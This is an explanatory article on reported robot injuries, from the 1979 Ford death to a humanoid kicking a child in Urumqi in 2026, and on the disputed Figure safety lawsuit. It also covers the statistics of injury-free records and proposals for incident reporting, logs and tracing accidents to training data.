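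The first reported robot death in the United States happened on 25 January 1979 at a Ford factory in Michigan, where robots fetched parts from shelves. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes a problem with the inventory system that day. A worker named Robert Williams climbed into the storage area to get parts himself, and a robot struck and killed him.

Later factory accidents are similar. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes the 2018 death of a 63-year-old employee who had adjusted a sensor inside a robot cell, the restricted area around a factory robot. The employee asked the operator to restart the equipment and watched the robots complete two cycles. During the third, the employee stepped into one robot's space, and the robot came down on the employee's head. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When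 Pinned By Gantry Robot* describes a 2017 case in which an employee was adjusting guide rails when the robot began its next cycle and pinned the employee against a conveyor.

A predictable robot is still unsafe if it can't detect a person in its way. A learned policy could do better because it can respond to what its cameras show, but only if it has learned to yield to people.

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach while performing a programmed kung-fu routine at a Children's Day event in Urumqi, China. The robot was a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. Lim (2026) reports in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* that the boy had leaned in close during a spinning kick. The organisers said he had no serious injuries and did not need to go to hospital, according to Kowal (2026) in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*.

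Prada (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". This fits a scripted routine, in which the robot can carry out every movement correctly and still kick a child. A barrier a few metres from the robot would probably have prevented the kick. In March, another humanoid had hit a child in the face during a dance show, again without serious injury. Lim identifies that robot as a G1 too.

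A robot described as "programmed" may still use machine learning, because engineers can fix the choreography in advance and train a neural network to perform it without falling over. Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) describes a similar approach for a 2026 stunt. The team used stunt artists' movements as a reference and trained a model in simulation to prepare robots to jump into a bucket of molten steel. It is unclear from the published accounts of the Urumqi accident whether the G1 used a network like this. If it did, the network was probably trained in simulation on a performer's kicks, rather than on recordings from homes.

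In July 2019, a painting robot slid off the top of a water tower, and the painter operating it fell too. The painter landed in a tree and suffered multiple fractures, according to The Machine Record's *Employee And Robot Painter Fall From Top Of Water Tower*. The painter may have been tied to the robot or standing in its path. Better training data would not have helped, because a person was controlling the robot.

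When people steer robots to collect data, however, an accident can affect a policy trained later. For example, the recordings of Tau Robotics' clumsy cleaning visit could become training demonstrations.

**Homes and farms.** There seems to be no published case of a household or farm robot with a learned policy injuring anyone. Simpler home robots have hurt people. In 2015, a robot vacuum in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and emergency workers had to free her. Vacuums of that period generally followed hand-written programs rather than learned policies, but the accident shows why it matters that datasets for robot arms include nobody lying down.

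### The lawsuit against Figure

The most serious claims about a humanoid meant for homes come from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety. He sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

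The complaint, as summarised in Mike Kalil's blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, alleges that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force that causes pain, more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. One robot allegedly malfunctioned and punched a steel refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep in the refrigerator. The complaint also alleges that robots behaved unpredictably and once came within two feet of kicking someone in the head.

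Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his claims in court, Futurism reports. No court had tested any of the claims at trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

Even if all the allegations are true, they provide little evidence about training data. The impact tests measured how hard the robot could hit, which depends mainly on its motors, weight and speed. The "malfunction" in the refrigerator incident could have been a broken part, a software bug or an error in a learned policy. The unpredictable behaviour sounds more like a possible policy error, but Kalil's summary doesn't identify what was controlling those robots.

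The trial might not settle these points either, because Gruendel is suing over his dismissal. He says he had received a raise and a good review weeks before he was fired. A jury could decide that Figure fired him for complaining without deciding what made a robot hit the refrigerator.

Gruendel also alleges that he raised concerns about the lack of an incident-reporting system as soon as he joined in 2024. If he is right, near misses from that period may exist only in employees' memories and whatever data the robots stored.

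| Case | Reported harm | What controlled the robot | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford factory, 1979 | One death | A fixed program | Well documented |
| South Korean home, 2015 | Hair caught in a vacuum | Probably a hand-written program | Press reports |
| US robot cell, 2018 | One death | Probably a fixed program | The Machine Record |
| Water tower, 2019 | Multiple fractures | An operator on site | The Machine Record |
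| Figure's refrigerator | Damage and a near miss | Unknown, an alleged malfunction | A disputed lawsuit |
| Shanxi festival, March 2026 | A child hit in the face | A dance routine | Press reports |
| Urumqi, June 2026 | A child kicked in the stomach | A kung-fu routine | Video and press reports |
| Tau's cleaning visit, 2026 | Objects knocked over | A remote operator for much of the work | One reporter |

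Nobody has traced any of these cases to training data, and in most of them a person or a fixed program was probably controlling the robot. The reports are therefore weak evidence that learned policies are dangerous. They are equally weak evidence that learned policies are safe, because few robots that use them have worked in homes so far, and an injury by one might be recorded only as "struck by robot".

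### How safe is a robot that has never hurt anyone?

A company might report that its robots have worked for 10,000 hours without an injury. To see what this shows, assume that injuries happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of having none in T hours is then e^(−λT). The highest rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

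$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

If a company records no injuries in 10,000 hours of robot use, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 10,000 hours, by what statisticians call the rule of three. If 1,000 homes each used such a robot for two hours a day, that rate would mean about 219 injuries in a year, over 730,000 hours of use. The real number could be far lower, or even zero, but the company's record would not rule out 219.

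Showing that injuries are rare takes a long time. To show that the injury rate is below one per million hours, the company would need 3 million hours without an injury. It would take about four years to collect those hours in its 1,000 homes.

Some published totals of robot operating hours are much smaller than 10,000. Sacra, which researches private companies, says the Figure 02 robot worked about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory. Even if nobody got hurt in that time, the record would be compatible with an average of one injury every 417 hours. A factory record is also weak evidence of how safe a robot would be in a home with a toddler.

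The rule assumes that the company hears about every injury, but a customer may not bother to report a bruised hand, and a guest may not know whom to call. If only one in ten injuries reaches the company's records, the limit for 10,000 hours rises from 3 injuries to 30.

It also assumes that the robot stays the same, but Weave's robots change every week. If a company had ten robots that each worked 40 hours a week, each policy would run for only 400 hours before the next one replaced it. A week without injuries would be compatible with a rate of up to 75 injuries per 10,000 hours. The company could combine the weeks, but only by assuming that no update had made the robot more dangerous. π∗0.6's temporary setback in box assembly shows that this isn't a safe assumption.

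Counting near misses would help, because they should happen much more often than injuries. Suppose an arm comes within 10 centimetres of someone's face once every 50 hours. In 400 hours, the company could expect about eight such events, enough to notice a problem before anyone gets hurt. But near misses cause no injuries, so somebody has to look for them in the logs.

### What car makers already have to report

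Crash reporting rules for automated cars offer a model for robot incident reports. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies that make or operate these cars to report crashes. Under rules from 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or involve a pedestrian.

A crash counts if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A similar rule for robots would stop a company from blaming every accident on a remote operator who took over at the last moment. If the policy swung the robot's arm towards a child and the operator took control half a second before the arm hit, the accident would still count against the policy.

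NHTSA's published reports have included the version of the driving system, unless the company marked it as confidential, and whether the person operating the car was inside it or remote. But companies don't have to describe the data their software learned from, and the crash reports don't give the total distance all their cars drove, which readers would need to calculate a crash rate. A robot register would similarly need the number of hours each policy worked, ideally with a separate count of the hours when someone was within reach.

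There appears to be no equivalent reporting duty for robots in US homes or on farms. Such a duty would put some burden on small companies, and early reports could make an honest company look more dangerous than one that kept poor records. The risk to honest companies is also a reason to require reports from every company, since under a voluntary system only those that report are embarrassed.

### What investigators would need from a robot

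A robot arm unloading a dishwasher might hit the hand of a child who reaches in. A report that read only "The robot malfunctioned" would not help anyone prevent a repeat. A useful report would contain four things.

1. **The model version.** Investigators need the exact policy that was running, along with the version of any safety filter. If the company has since updated the robot, testing the new policy may not reproduce the accident.
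2. **The logs.** These should cover at least the 30 seconds before the accident and include the camera images, the instruction, the movement the policy proposed, the movement the filter allowed and what the motors actually did. If the policy proposed a retreat but the arm moved forward, the fault probably lies in the filter or the hardware.
3. **The operator's role.** A record of who was in control at each moment would separate a policy's error from a person's. It should include any video delay.
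4. **The nearest training episodes.** These are the recorded moments that most resemble the accident.

Researchers have already proposed something like the second item, an "ethical black box" that stores what a robot sensed and did, much like an aircraft's flight recorder (World Economic Forum, 2022). Its designers had tested several versions on small robots and drafted an open standard, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). For a learned policy, the recorder would also have to store the model version.

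Companies need to keep a robot's logs after they dispose of the robot. Figure retired its Figure 02 fleet in September 2026 and used the molten steel stunt to dispose of robots without exposing their hardware designs. Investigators can't examine a melted robot, but they could still examine stored data and test results.

Developers can find the nearest episodes with existing methods and some computing. A policy turns each image into a list of numbers that represents the scene. A developer can calculate this list for the moment before the accident, then search the training recordings for the moments with the most similar lists. Suppose the developer examines the 50 closest matches. If the arm keeps moving towards a person's hand in 20 of them, the policy may have learned that movement from its demonstrators. If none of the 50 contains a hand, the training data probably lacked examples of hands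 in similar scenes. If the arm backs away from a hand in nearly all of them, the developer should look for another cause, such as a blocked camera or a false cue.

A training episode can resemble an accident without having caused it. To check for a causal link, the developer could estimate each episode's influence on the policy, or retrain the policy without the suspected episodes and test it in a simulated version of the scene. No published investigation of a robot injury appears to include either check.

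The closest matches might come from another family's kitchen, so investigators should be able to see them without publishing them. Some families may also have asked the company to delete their recordings. The company can still keep a list of the episodes each version learned from and their safety labels, so that investigators at least know what is missing.
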